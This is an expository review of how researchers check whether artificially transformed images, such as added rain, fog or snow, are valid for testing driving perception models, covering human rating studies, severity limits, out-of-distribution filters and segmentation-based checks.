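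Weather also has effects that don't appear in the camera image, such as reducing a car's grip on the road. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 12 metres to brake to a stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, and about 49 metres if it is 0.2, a plausible value for packed snow. PerturbationDrive changes the camera's frames on their way from the simulator to the driving system, so adding snow to them doesn't make the simulated road more slippery. In that test, a car travelling at this speed that starts braking 30 metres from a stationary lorry will stop in time, but it would hit the lorry on a real road covered in packed snow.

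## How do people decide which transformed images to keep?

All of these techniques sometimes produce bad pictures, so in many studies people decide what is fit to use. They may reject a whole type of transformation, judge pictures one at a time, or set a limit on severity. The questions they answer are quite different, and few are about whether the picture looks like real rain or fog.

### Rejecting whole types of transformation

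The easiest method is to have a few experts look at samples of each transformation and drop the unsuitable ones. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) did this for the first version of PerturbationDrive in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 types of transformation from the literature and kept the 32 they judged to preserve the meaning of the scene and produce a valid driving image.

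The team excluded rotation, reflection and shearing because even a person may be unable to say how to steer after such changes. A large rotation turns the road upside down, reflection adds a flipped copy of the scene, and shearing pushes part of the view out of the frame. The team also dropped style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of an artwork, because it exaggerates textures and colours. They dropped CycleGAN, an image-translation network, because it works only on pictures that resemble its training images. For a model that outlines roads and vehicles, they also excluded shifting and scaling, because they would have had to distort the correct outlines to match.

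They set the top severity by strengthening each effect until they could no longer understand the scene and then going back one level, much as they did for the later version of the library. They divided the range below that level into five equal steps.

This procedure mostly tests whether people can still read the image. The team kept black zigzags, dotted lines, black rectangles and a filter that swaps or inverts colours, because the road remains visible. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that many of their effects do not represent anything that occurs naturally on the road. They removed style transfer for looking unrealistic but kept a filter that can turn a blue sky orange. They also removed image translation, although people in Tremblay and colleagues' study had rated a network's rain as more realistic than simulated streaks. A failure on one of the 32 remaining types therefore shows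 that a model failed on an image the team could read, but that image may not resemble anything a car will meet.

The severity limit is probably too high as well. Someone who has watched a picture degrade step by step already knows where the road is, and may still see it when someone new to the picture no longer could.

Experts working on another task can reach the opposite verdict on the same transformation. Xie, Li and Chen (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction*, tested programs that describe pictures in words. They kept rotation, cutting off the black corners it creates, because a tilted photograph of a cat still shows a cat. They objected to tools that insert or remove objects. In the output of two such tools they found an oven in a pond, an elephant in the sky, shadows of oranges that were no longer there, and a cat's head without its body.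 So they used only cropping, stretching and rotation, which add nothing to a picture. The examples make a good checklist for inspecting edited images (context, size, support, shadows, leftover parts), but Xie and colleagues chose them to illustrate the faults of rival tools, so the examples don't show how common each fault is.

### Asking a panel about single images

A transformation that usually works can still spoil a particular image, and only someone who looks at that image will notice. In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) asked a panel to judge transformed images. Their tool, RMT, lets a tester write a rule in English, such as "if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, then the car should slow down", and then generates images to test whether a driving model follows it. From 942 road images and seven rules, RMT made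 3,846 transformed images. Three driving models broke the rules 2,184, 1,314 and 941 times.

The team sampled 345 pairs of original and transformed images. It recruited 64 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and discarded the answers of three who had less than a year's driving experience. For each pair, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the transformed image looked real and whether the model's new prediction was reasonable.

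The transformed images scored well. Images with added pedestrians or road signs averaged about 6, those with lane lines removed or artificial night scored above 5, and those with buildings replaced by trees scored about 4.7. It is hard to judge how good a 6 is because participants saw the original photographs but did not rate them. Tremblay and colleagues' raters scored even real photographs of rain well below the maximum.

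If a broken rule reveals a model error, drivers should find the predictions that break it unreasonable. For most rules, however, the median rating for predictions was 6. Deng and colleagues still concluded that the violations were probably real errors, and pointed out that their random sample contained few of them. Violations made up about 5 percent of the pairs for an added pedestrian, compared with 31 percent for trees and 35 percent for night. For trees and night, drivers did give lower ratings when the model broke the rule. But across the whole sample, the paper reports a higher average rating for violations than for non-violations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the violations were errors. The study therefore supports using the transformed images better than it supports counting violations as errors.

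The rules themselves may be flawed. For example, a rule might expect a driver to slow down for a pedestrian on the pavement, but a driver who doesn't slow down isn't obviously doing anything wrong, however real the pedestrian looks. A panel that sees only the picture would not notice this problem.

Another approach is to give people the same task as the model. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, did this for models that take a picture and a written instruction. Their program damaged the picture, the instruction or both, searching for changes that made a model misplace the boxes it drew around requested objects. The image effects came from Lambertenghi and colleagues' collection and included blur, noise, fog and snow. Participants saw the same damaged picture and instruction as the model, and could either draw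 the boxes themselves or reject the task as unclear. The team accepted 62 crowd tasks of 48 cases each, which gave 2,976 assessments of 144 different cases.

Participants accepted between 60.2 and 75.9 percent of the cases, depending on which of four models the program had targeted. Each answer's score was the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect answer scores 1. People who accepted a case averaged between 0.467 and 0.540, while the models averaged between 0.012 and 0.243. Even with every rejection counted as zero, people scored between 0.303 and 0.416, higher than the model in each group.

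A box in the right place is better evidence than an opinion because it shows that the person found the object. The method also helps show whether the instruction or the image is at fault. In the cases aimed at the model Qwen, participants blamed an unclear instruction in 21.6 percent of assessments and an unclear image in 11.5 percent, so an image-only filter would have missed most of the bad cases.

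Still, a human average of about 0.5 is not high, given that the team had excluded any original picture on which the model scored below 0.5. Apart from attention checks, participants saw only generated cases, so it is unclear how much of their inaccuracy came from the damage to the pictures and how much from careless drawing. The program also selected cases on which the models did poorly, which exaggerates people's advantage over the models on altered pictures in general.

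### Measuring how much damage people tolerate

Testers can avoid judging every image by finding out in advance how much an image can be distorted before people no longer recognise what it shows. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed that a perception model should withstand any change that doesn't alter what a person perceives. This includes changes too slight to notice and visible changes that leave an object recognisable. In this early proposal, they used a formula to predict what people can see instead of testing people. When they added noise that was invisible according to the formula, the object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light.

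A later study, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022), reports experiments with about 2,000 participants. The team started with 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and Albumentations, used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to find the safety-related ones, and selected eight. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a screen of noise, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". For each transformation, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and collected five answers per picture. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

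They then needed a common scale of damage. A software setting is a poor one, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide it in a bright one. So they used visual information fidelity (VIF), a measure that estimates from the statistics of natural scenes how much of the original's visual information survives. For a visible change that makes the picture worse, they defined the visual change as

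$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}.$$

A value of 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. Changes also received a 0 if a second measure classed them as invisible or if they improved the picture.

The team sorted the pairs by visual change, grouped them into intervals, and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find the amount of visual change at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this was 0.84. They repeated the analysis for consistency, meaning how often people gave the altered picture the same answer as the original, right or wrong, and the limit for frost was 0.91.

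| Transformation | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86.)

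Each limit defines a human-tolerated range, and each range leads to a requirement for the model. *Correctness preservation* requires that accuracy on altered images within the range be at least as high as on the originals:

$$m(\text{altered images with } \Delta_v \le t_c) \ge m(\text{original images}),$$

where *m* is accuracy and $t_c$ is the limit from the middle column. *Prediction preservation* requires the model to keep its original answers across the consistency range as often as it does under the mildest 5 percent of changes. This requirement needs no correct labels, so a tester can apply it to unlabelled footage, but a model that is consistently wrong can meet it.

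Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Models trained on ImageNet mostly fell short by small amounts. ResNet50, for example, recognised cars with 99.53 percent accuracy in the original images and 99.08 percent when noise was added. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, did worse, and one lost 8 percentage points when the contrast changed.

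The pass mark is strict because it allows no drop in accuracy, whereas the human limit is set at the point where a drop first became statistically detectable. With fewer participants, the drop in human accuracy would be harder to detect, so the limit would tend to rise and the test would be harder for the models.

ImageNet-C's five severity levels don't match the ranges people tolerate well. Its brightness levels include some images that people misread, while its noise, defocus blur and frost levels leave out more distorted images that people can still recognize. The choice of range can change which model looks best. RLAT, one of seven models tested on CIFAR-10 pictures, had the highest accuracy on the benchmark's JPEG-compressed images but came fifth on correctness preservation.

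In a follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 object categories. They found that ImageNet-C covers between 33 percent (motion blur) and 59 percent (brightness) of the full scale from 0 to 1.

None of these limits measures realism. The experiment shows that people can recognise a car through ImageNet-C's artificial frost, but not that the result looks like a frosted windscreen. VIF narrows the method further because it suits noise, blur and changes of brightness or colour, but not geometric changes. It also suits image editors poorly. An editor that redraws a street in the rain changes fine detail almost everywhere, so the picture could score as badly damaged even if every car were clearly visible.

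### Wording, viewing time and expertise

People would accept a picture crossed by black zigzags if asked "can you see the road?" but not if asked "does this look real?". Subtler differences in wording may matter too. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that changes one detail in a picture's caption and has a diffusion model redraw the picture to match. Five crowd workers checked whether the original label still applied to each picture, and at least four had to agree. In a random sample of 300 pictures, only one no longer matched its label. In a separate set of 100 that the classifier ResNet18 had misclassified, 82.7 percent were valid.

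These two results are hard to reconcile. ResNet18 misclassified 53 percent of the tool's pictures, so the random sample should have contained about 160 of its failures. If 17.3 percent of those were invalid, the workers should have found about 28 invalid pictures, but they found one. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The cause may be that the study asked a general question about the random sample and a more focused one about the failures.

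Viewing time has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with machines fair, but the people who originally labelled the photographs could take as long as they needed. Some pictures that people misread in 200 milliseconds would be clear after two seconds, so using these limits to remove unreadable images would also remove some readable ones.

People can cope with more heavily transformed images when there are fewer possible answers. Choosing between "car" and "not car" is easy, and a guess is right half the time. People could still do it with defocused pictures up to a visual change of 0.98, when nearly all the measured information was gone. A blurred shape on a road may be enough to suggest a car, but finding a pedestrian beside it would take more detail. The limits also depend on the pictures. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on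 ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on CIFAR-10's tiny ones.

Which experts are suitable depends on the question. Deng and colleagues wanted drivers because they were asking about speed and steering. Driving experience is less useful for noticing that artificial fog doesn't thicken with distance. A crowd can reliably tell whether a picture contains a car, but judging whether the rain in it looks realistic may take someone who knows about cameras and weather.

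People are also an imperfect guide to which images a model can recognize. In Shen and colleagues' study, three models were more accurate than people under Gaussian noise with a visual change above 0.85. Discarding every image that people can't recognize would therefore remove some that a good model still gets right. Four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, but most models performed better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. A person who approves images with one kind of noise by eye can't tell that another kind would change the model's score.

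### Disagreement and cost

Raters often disagree. For RMT, the average agreement was 0.48 on whether images looked real and 0.37 on whether predictions were reasonable, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is tolerable for comparing average ratings, but less so for a filter, which has to accept or reject each image.

Agreement was lower in Weissl and colleagues' study, which reported a value of 0.2 for the choice between drawing boxes and rejecting the task. Their statistic treats 50 percent agreement as chance when there are two outcomes. If *P* is the share of pairs of raters who agree, then

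$$\kappa = \frac{P - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.2, \quad \text{so } P = 0.6.$$

Two raters made the same choice about 60 percent of the time. Participants accepted about two-thirds of cases overall, and raters who accepted two-thirds at random would agree 56 percent of the time. A single person's verdict is therefore very weak evidence about a particular case, though the overall acceptance rate may be informative. Agreement was highest for driving scenes and lowest for pictures with several kinds of object, where people can reasonably disagree about whether something blurred or half-hidden is still recognisable.

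Some studies leave out disputed images. *DILLEMA* discarded questions on which fewer than four of five workers agreed. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) had two people assess each image and counted only those on which both agreed. The remaining verdicts are more trustworthy, but the disputed images are likely to be the borderline ones, for which testers most need a rule.

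More raters would help, but they would also cost more. Weissl and colleagues paid about €124, or 4 cents per assessment. That is cheap for a sample, but *DILLEMA*'s tool produced 125,000 test images from ImageNet, and five assessments of each at the same price would cost about €26,000. A new generator would need a new round of assessments. Low pay can also affect quality. RMT's raters received 50 cents for a task of about 15 minutes, which gave them little reason to look closely.

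Severity limits make better use of human testing because testers can reuse them. When Hu and colleagues recalculated their curves from random subsets containing 60 percent of the pictures, the results did not change significantly, which suggests that the limits hold for new pictures of the same kind. Shen and colleagues proposed reusing human results across corruptions that people cannot tell apart. Checking whether two corruptions were that similar took about five minutes, compared with more than five hours for a full experiment. Reuse works only where an average limit is good enough, because a picture below the limit can still be unreadable.

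### Judging only the failures

Another way to save money is to show people only the images that a model got wrong. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* did this with 364 participants, who judged whether each image still belonged to the task and still matched its original label. The study used people rather than automatic checks because those checks can miss a change in the correct label.

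Having people review only the images the model got wrong is sensible for finding faults, because removing the unreadable ones saves engineers from investigating false alarms. It is less suitable for estimating a failure rate, because unreadable images that the model happened to get right stay in the count and make the rate too low.

The share of invalid images among the failures also depends on the model. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which the images that caused failures were more often invalid when the generator targeted a good model than when it targeted a poor one. A good model classifies most valid images correctly, so the generator may have to distort an image further before the model fails. A tester who has checked one model's failures therefore can't assume that the same share will be valid for its successor.

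It would be safer to show people a mixture of passed and failed images without telling them which is which. Deng and colleagues did this, but they sampled at random, so some of their rules had hardly any failures to judge. They planned to balance the two groups in future work. To get an overall rate from balanced groups, a tester must weight each group by its true share of the images.

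## Can comparison with real images detect unrealistic ones automatically?

Paying several people to look at every image soon becomes expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Most of their filters learn what real images look like, usually from the perception model's training data. They then measure how far each test image is from those real images and reject any beyond a threshold. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

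Comparison with real images is appealing because nobody has to define realism. However, an image can be far from the training data for reasons other than being unrealistic. For example, a real photograph of a foggy street is far from a collection of sunny ones. A meaningless picture can also be close to that collection if its textures are familiar.

### Compressing an image and rebuilding it

Two of the best-known filters use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it:

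1. The first network, the encoder, turns the image into a short code. For each number in the code, it gives a mean and a variance instead of a single value.
2. The program draws a random value for each number from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. The second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from those values.
4. During training, the program adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

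$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

5. After training, the tester runs a new image through both networks and measures how badly the copy matches.

The second term of the loss measures how far the code's distribution, $q(z \mid x)$, is from a standard normal distribution. Keeping this term small stops the codes from scattering, so the decoder can also handle codes between those it received in training.

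A picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. The code is much shorter and cannot store every pixel, so the networks have to rely on regularities such as MNIST's plain black background. They reproduce an image almost exactly if it follows these regularities and distort it if it doesn't.

### Setting the threshold

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used known outliers to set the threshold. Their filter, which later papers call DAIV, has a decoder that gives a mean and a variance for every pixel. The filter uses these to calculate how probable the original image is as a reconstruction, and it rejects images with a low probability. The known outliers came from a second dataset with the same image size but different subjects. For MNIST, the team used pictures of clothing. For SVHN, a collection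 of house numbers cropped from street photographs, they used CIFAR-10. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, a score that balances missed outliers against false alarms.

The filter separated digits from clothes almost perfectly, with an F-measure of 0.99 out of 1. A slightly damaged digit resembles a normal digit much more than a shirt does, so the score is little evidence of how the filter handles test images. When Dola and colleagues applied it to the output of three test generators, it classed an average of 42 percent of the images as invalid.

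They then repeated the work with a different model of real images, PixelCNN++, which also had an F-measure of 0.99 on digits and clothes. The two models' results differed for DLFuzz, a generator that adds faint noise to a seed image. The autoencoder had rejected between 36 and 46 percent of DLFuzz's digits for three classifiers and under 1 percent for a fourth, but PixelCNN++ rejected all the digits for all four. The F-measures alone give a tester no reason to prefer either result.

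SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) presented in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, needs no outliers. It measures the average squared difference between an image *x* and its reconstruction *x′*:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc}\big)^2,$$

where *W*, *H* and *C* are the image's width, height and number of colour channels. If the errors in single pixels are roughly normal, this average approximately follows a Gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive values. The program fits such a curve to the errors on ordinary images. The tester then picks an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the error that leaves a share ε of the curve above it:

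$$\theta = F^{-1}(1 - \varepsilon),$$

where *F* is the cumulative distribution.

In an example from Stocco and colleagues, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and about 0.065 for 1 percent. The tester can therefore control how many familiar images the filter rejects by mistake, but not how many bad images it accepts.

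### Checking the filters against people

Riccio and Tonella compared both filters with human judgement. They ran five generators that searched for images a classifier would misclassify. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a network that generates images. DeepJanus converts a digit to a line drawing and bends the lines. Each generator produced 100 images from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, and all except DeepJanus also produced 20 from ImageNet.

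The team recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of them classified each image or marked it as outside the task. Averaged over the filters and datasets, 84 percent of the images passed the automatic check, and the filters' results matched people's judgments 78 percent of the time.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because people could read most of the images. By the same averaging, a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88 percent of the time. The errors show the problem more clearly:

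| Dataset | Filter | Readable images rejected | Unreadable images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DAIV | 138 of 459 | 19 of 19 |
| MNIST | SelfOracle | 60 of 459 | 19 of 19 |
| SVHN | DAIV | 78 of 296 | 30 of 70 |
| SVHN | SelfOracle | 47 of 296 | 41 of 70 |
| ImageNet | Both | 0 of 64 | 6 of 6 |

On MNIST, people could read every rejected image, so all the unreadable images were wrongly accepted. Across the three datasets, people could read 216 of the 256 images that DAIV rejected and 107 of the 136 that SelfOracle rejected.

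The filters rejected the readable digits because of details that people ignore. DeepXplore and DLFuzz changed some black background pixels to grey, which never occurs in MNIST, so the autoencoders copied those images badly. On SVHN, the filters rejected all but one of DeepJanus's images. These black-and-white outlines look nothing like colour photographs of house numbers, but people could read 46 of the 76 images on which they agreed. Nearly all of the filters' correct rejections on SVHN came from rejecting almost every image in this one style.

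On ImageNet, the autoencoders made the opposite error. Its photographs are so varied that the autoencoders learned to copy almost any texture, and could therefore also copy Sinvad's incoherent patchworks. DAIV also needed outliers, and Riccio and Tonella used celebrity faces, following its developers' advice to choose a different subject. But faces share many textures with other photographs, and no threshold separated them well from the ImageNet images.

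Neither filter checks whether the correct answer has changed. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house-number images. People judged 90 percent of these images valid, but only 9 percent of the valid ones still showed the original digit. Averaged over the five generators, 38 percent of valid house-number images kept their label, compared with about 79 percent for MNIST and 93 percent for ImageNet. The generators kept only images that the classifier appeared to get wrong, so changed labels are probably more common in this sample than among altered images in general.

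The ImageNet finding rests on very few pictures. Each generator supplied only 20, and only six of those the two raters agreed on were unreadable. The study also used just one class per dataset, the digit 5 or pizza. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the raters disagreed, including about a quarter of the house numbers and half of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, so the filters' performance on these borderline images is unknown. None of the generators simulated weather.

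*XMutant* (2025), which describes a newer test generator, uses SelfOracle to check image validity, citing its high agreement with people in this study. The paper also has people check validity and labels, a sensible precaution given the errors above.

### Why a probable image can be unrealistic

A better autoencoder would fix some of these mistakes, but reconstruction error would still be only a rough estimate of how improbable an image is under a model of real images. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, argues that even the exact probability would be the wrong measure.

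Models of natural photographs generally give a high probability to a flat picture of a single colour, though it looks like almost no photograph. Similarly, if a coin lands heads slightly more than half the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw that would suspect a trick.

A common remedy is to check for typicality, meaning that an image's probability is close to the value real images usually have. This also fails because, although real images are very likely to be typical, many unrealistic ones are too. With a fair coin, every sequence of 1,000 tosses has the same probability, so 1,000 heads is as typical as any other result. Theis gives a second example in which the "real" images are random noise. Typicality then depends only on the overall size of the pixel values, so a portrait with the right contrast would pass as noise.

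Both measures start by assuming that the image came from the real source and then ask how probable it is. A tester needs to know whether it came from that source at all, which also depends on what else could have produced it. A run of 1,000 heads is suspicious because there is a much simpler explanation, such as a program that always prints "heads". Theis expresses this as

$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x),$$

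where *P(x)* is the probability of the image under the real source and *K(x)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A high *U* means the image is unrealistic. For 1,000 heads, the first term is 1,000 bits and a very short program will do, so *U* is high. For an ordinary sequence of tosses, no program is much shorter than the sequence itself, so *U* is close to zero.

No program can calculate *K* for every image, so a filter can only approximate this standard. Theis reports that Serrà and colleagues (2020) replaced *K* with a crude approximation, the size of a losslessly compressed image file. This almost eliminated a known fault in which a model trained on one set of images gives a higher probability to a different set. Dola and colleagues had chosen MNIST and SVHN partly because their models do not have this fault.

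The formula also makes realism relative to a source. A white digit on a black background is realistic as an MNIST image but not as a street photograph. Testers who simulate weather therefore must decide which real images to use as the source, and the perception model's training data can be a poor choice.

### When the filter rejects real rain

In DeepRoad, Zhang and colleagues combined their weather generator with a filter based on learned features. The filter passes each image through VGGNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and records features of the scene's content and textures. It reduces these features to three numbers, then averages the distances from the image to the 100 nearest of 600 training images of sunny roads.

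When Zhang and colleagues tried the filter on real footage with a threshold of 2.5, it rejected 100 percent of the rainy images, 85 percent of the snowy ones and 21 percent of the sunny ones. This is useful in a moving car, where the system can alert the driver to take over in conditions it wasn't trained on. But as a filter for test images, it would reject real rainy images, and it would accept artificial ones only if they looked more like sunny images than any of the real rainy ones did.

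The experiment may exaggerate the effect of the weather. The rainy and snowy images each came from a single YouTube video, while the sunny ones came from the same Udacity collection as the training images. Some of the distance could be due to a different camera or road.

SelfOracle was likewise an alarm before testers used it as a filter. Stocco and colleagues added rain, snow, fog and darkness to a driving simulator and checked whether the reconstruction error rose before a car crashed or left the road. With a variational autoencoder and a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, SelfOracle gave a warning before 77 percent of these incidents. It also gave one in 12 percent of the other stretches of driving they counted under the altered conditions. (Their own version of DeepRoad's filter caught 33 percent of incidents, with a slightly lower false-alarm rate of 10 percent.)

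This success is a drawback when SelfOracle is used to filter test images. It would reject images from the moments before a crash far more often than images from harmless moments, so removing the images it rejects could hide many of the failures the test was meant to find.

The conflict follows from the definition of an outlier. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an input whose probability under the training data is close to zero. By this definition, rain is a corner case for a model trained only in clear weather, and stops being one once rain is added to the training data. Robustness tests often test conditions missing from the training data.

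In a covariate shift, the images look different but the correct answers stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In a semantic shift, something new appears, such as an unfamiliar animal on the road. Artificial weather is meant to cause a covariate shift, so a filter that rejects all large covariate shifts defeats the purpose of the test.

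### Using real bad weather as the reference

An obvious solution is to compare artificial rain with photographs of real rain. *A-BDD* (2024) does this for a large set of altered street photographs. The originals come from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and the added effects include fog, overcast skies, sun glare and several aspects of rain, each at five severities.

It uses two measures that compare whole sets of images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes both sets through Inception, an image classifier, and treats each set's features as a normal distribution. If the real and altered sets have means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_a$ and covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_a$, then

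$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_a\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_a - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_a)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower value means the sets are closer. CMMD compares the two sets using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It does not assume a normal distribution and needs fewer images.

The choice of measure matters even for real photographs. FID barely distinguished rain from overcast weather in BDD100K: rain pictures scored 60.5 against one another, 64.9 against overcast scenes and 73.6 against clear ones. CMMD separated them more clearly, with values of 0.02, 0.38 and 0.64. BDD100K had too few foggy photographs for a stable FID result. Testers make artificial bad-weather images because real ones are scarce, and this scarcity also makes the artificial ones hard to check.

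Of the 35 altered sets in *A-BDD*, 27 were closer by FID to BDD100K's real rain than anything the *A-BDD* developers made with Albumentations. That supports the more elaborate effects, but only 20 of the 35 sets contain streaks, puddles, wet roads or drops on the lens, so at least seven sets with none of these features were also closer to real rain than Albumentations' rain was. Ruck and colleagues likewise found that some bluish pictures with no visible rain were close to real rain photographs by Mahalanobis distance.

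Differences between datasets can also affect CMMD more than the weather does. ACDC, another driving dataset, contains both rainy and clear photographs, and the CMMD between them was 0.86. It was 4.5 between ACDC's rainy photographs and the unaltered BDD100K photographs. A tester who used ACDC as the reference might therefore reject good artificial rain because the underlying photographs came from a different camera or country.

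*A-BDD* mainly examines whether altered images produce features in a network similar to those from real bad weather, and treats visual realism as secondary. Feature similarity is closer to what matters when testing a perception model. As a check, its developers gave a segmentation model extra training on each altered set and tested it on ACDC's rain images. Sets with a lower FID or CMMD tended to help more. But the set that helped most, raising the model's overlap score from 50.7 to 52.1 percent, had an FID of 126.0, slightly worse than the 124.1 of the unaltered photographs. Also, Inception and CLIP were not trained for driving, so their features may differ from those the tested model relies on.

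A set-level measure can help a tester choose between two rain effects, but it cannot reject a single bad picture, because one picture hardly changes the average of a large set. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) gets around this by cutting each picture into six patches and calculating FID on those, but six patches are very few for a measure that needs large samples. The study chose FID for further work because it is the most commonly used measure, which is weak evidence that it suits this purpose.

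### Newer filters

Some recent detectors make the original conflict worse. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses features from large pretrained vision models to detect both covariate and semantic shifts, and cites earlier comparisons in which other methods detected covariate shifts better than variational autoencoders. A more sensitive detector flags real rain more often, so a tester who uses it to filter out unrealistic images will also lose more valid ones.

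Knowing what kind of change has occurred would be more useful. Schmidt and colleagues use separate detectors for unfamiliar objects and for changes to the whole image. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also proposes a way to distinguish between shifts of the same type. A tester could use such a system to keep images with changed weather and discard those with strange new objects. But realistic fog and a flat grey haze are both covariate shifts, so the tester would still need a way to tell them apart.

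*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, a filter that compares each altered image with its own seed image instead of relying only on the training data. It calculates 13 measures, including the visual information fidelity that Hu and colleagues used and the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder. A small classifier learns from human verdicts which combinations of values indicate a valid image. When its confidence is too low, it passes a few images to a person, learns from the answers and classifies again.

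The team tested HiL-TV on Hu and colleagues' images and on pictures of power-grid equipment with added fog, rain and snow. An inspection company had made the power-grid images to prepare its software for other climates, for example by adding Canadian snow to South Korean scenes. Because people had judged some snowy images acceptable, the filter could learn to accept snow even if the inspection software had never trained on it. The invalid examples included a white-out in which even experts could not have found a fault, and a scene with nonsensical snowflakes.

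With the same amount of human labelling as the older filters, HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97 percent. Even without repeatedly questioning a person, combining the 13 measures improved accuracy by 15 percent over reconstruction error alone and by 4.6 percent over visual information fidelity alone. HiL-TV's result is the best for an automatic filter on artificial weather among these studies, but it depends on people labelling part of each dataset first. Ghobari and colleagues note that thresholds for single measures may not carry over to other datasets, so a tester with new images would probably need new labels. The filter also learns its annotators' standards, so if they accept fog that is equally thick at every distance, it will too.

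## Can segmentation checks and vision-language models do the filtering?

HiL-TV needs people to label part of every new dataset. Two other kinds of filter avoid most of that work. A segmentation check tests whether an edit has changed the shape of the road and ignores nearly everything else. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in words, so a tester can show it the picture and ask whether the rain looks real.

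### Comparing road masks

The segmentation check OC-TSS (one-class targeted semantic segmentation) has four steps:

1. A segmentation network marks each pixel of the seed image as road or background.
2. The same network marks the transformed image.
3. A program compares the two road masks and calculates a similarity from 0 to 1.
4. The tester rejects the image if the similarity is below a threshold.

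A common way to compare two road masks is to divide the area that both mark as road by the area that at least one marks as road. Suppose the road covers 10,000 pixels in each picture, but an edit bends it so that only 9,000 pixels overlap. Together the masks cover 11,000 pixels, so the score is 0.82, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject the image.

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, introduced OC-TSS for a different purpose, to find out which networks best turn simulator pictures into realistic ones. They used simulated and real pictures of the same scenes, some from city streets and some from an 11-metre indoor track for a model car. They translated the simulated pictures with two types of GAN, then ran a vehicle detector and a steering model on the results. They measured how closely various image-quality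 metrics tracked the difference between a model's error on a translated picture and its error on the matching photograph.

Most measures that compare single images gave inconsistent results. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares pixels, should be higher when a model's error is closer to normal. It was for the steering model, but for the detector it was often lower. OC-TSS compared only the road for steering and only the vehicles for detection, and its correlation with prediction error always had the right sign, ranging from 0.15 to 0.57. Comparing the masks of all classes, including sky and surroundings, gave correlations from −0.09 to 0.26.

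Even a correlation of 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation in error, and a correlation of 0.15 explains about 2 percent. A good match between masks is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond to the picture as it would to a photograph.

### Three editing strategies and 600 failures

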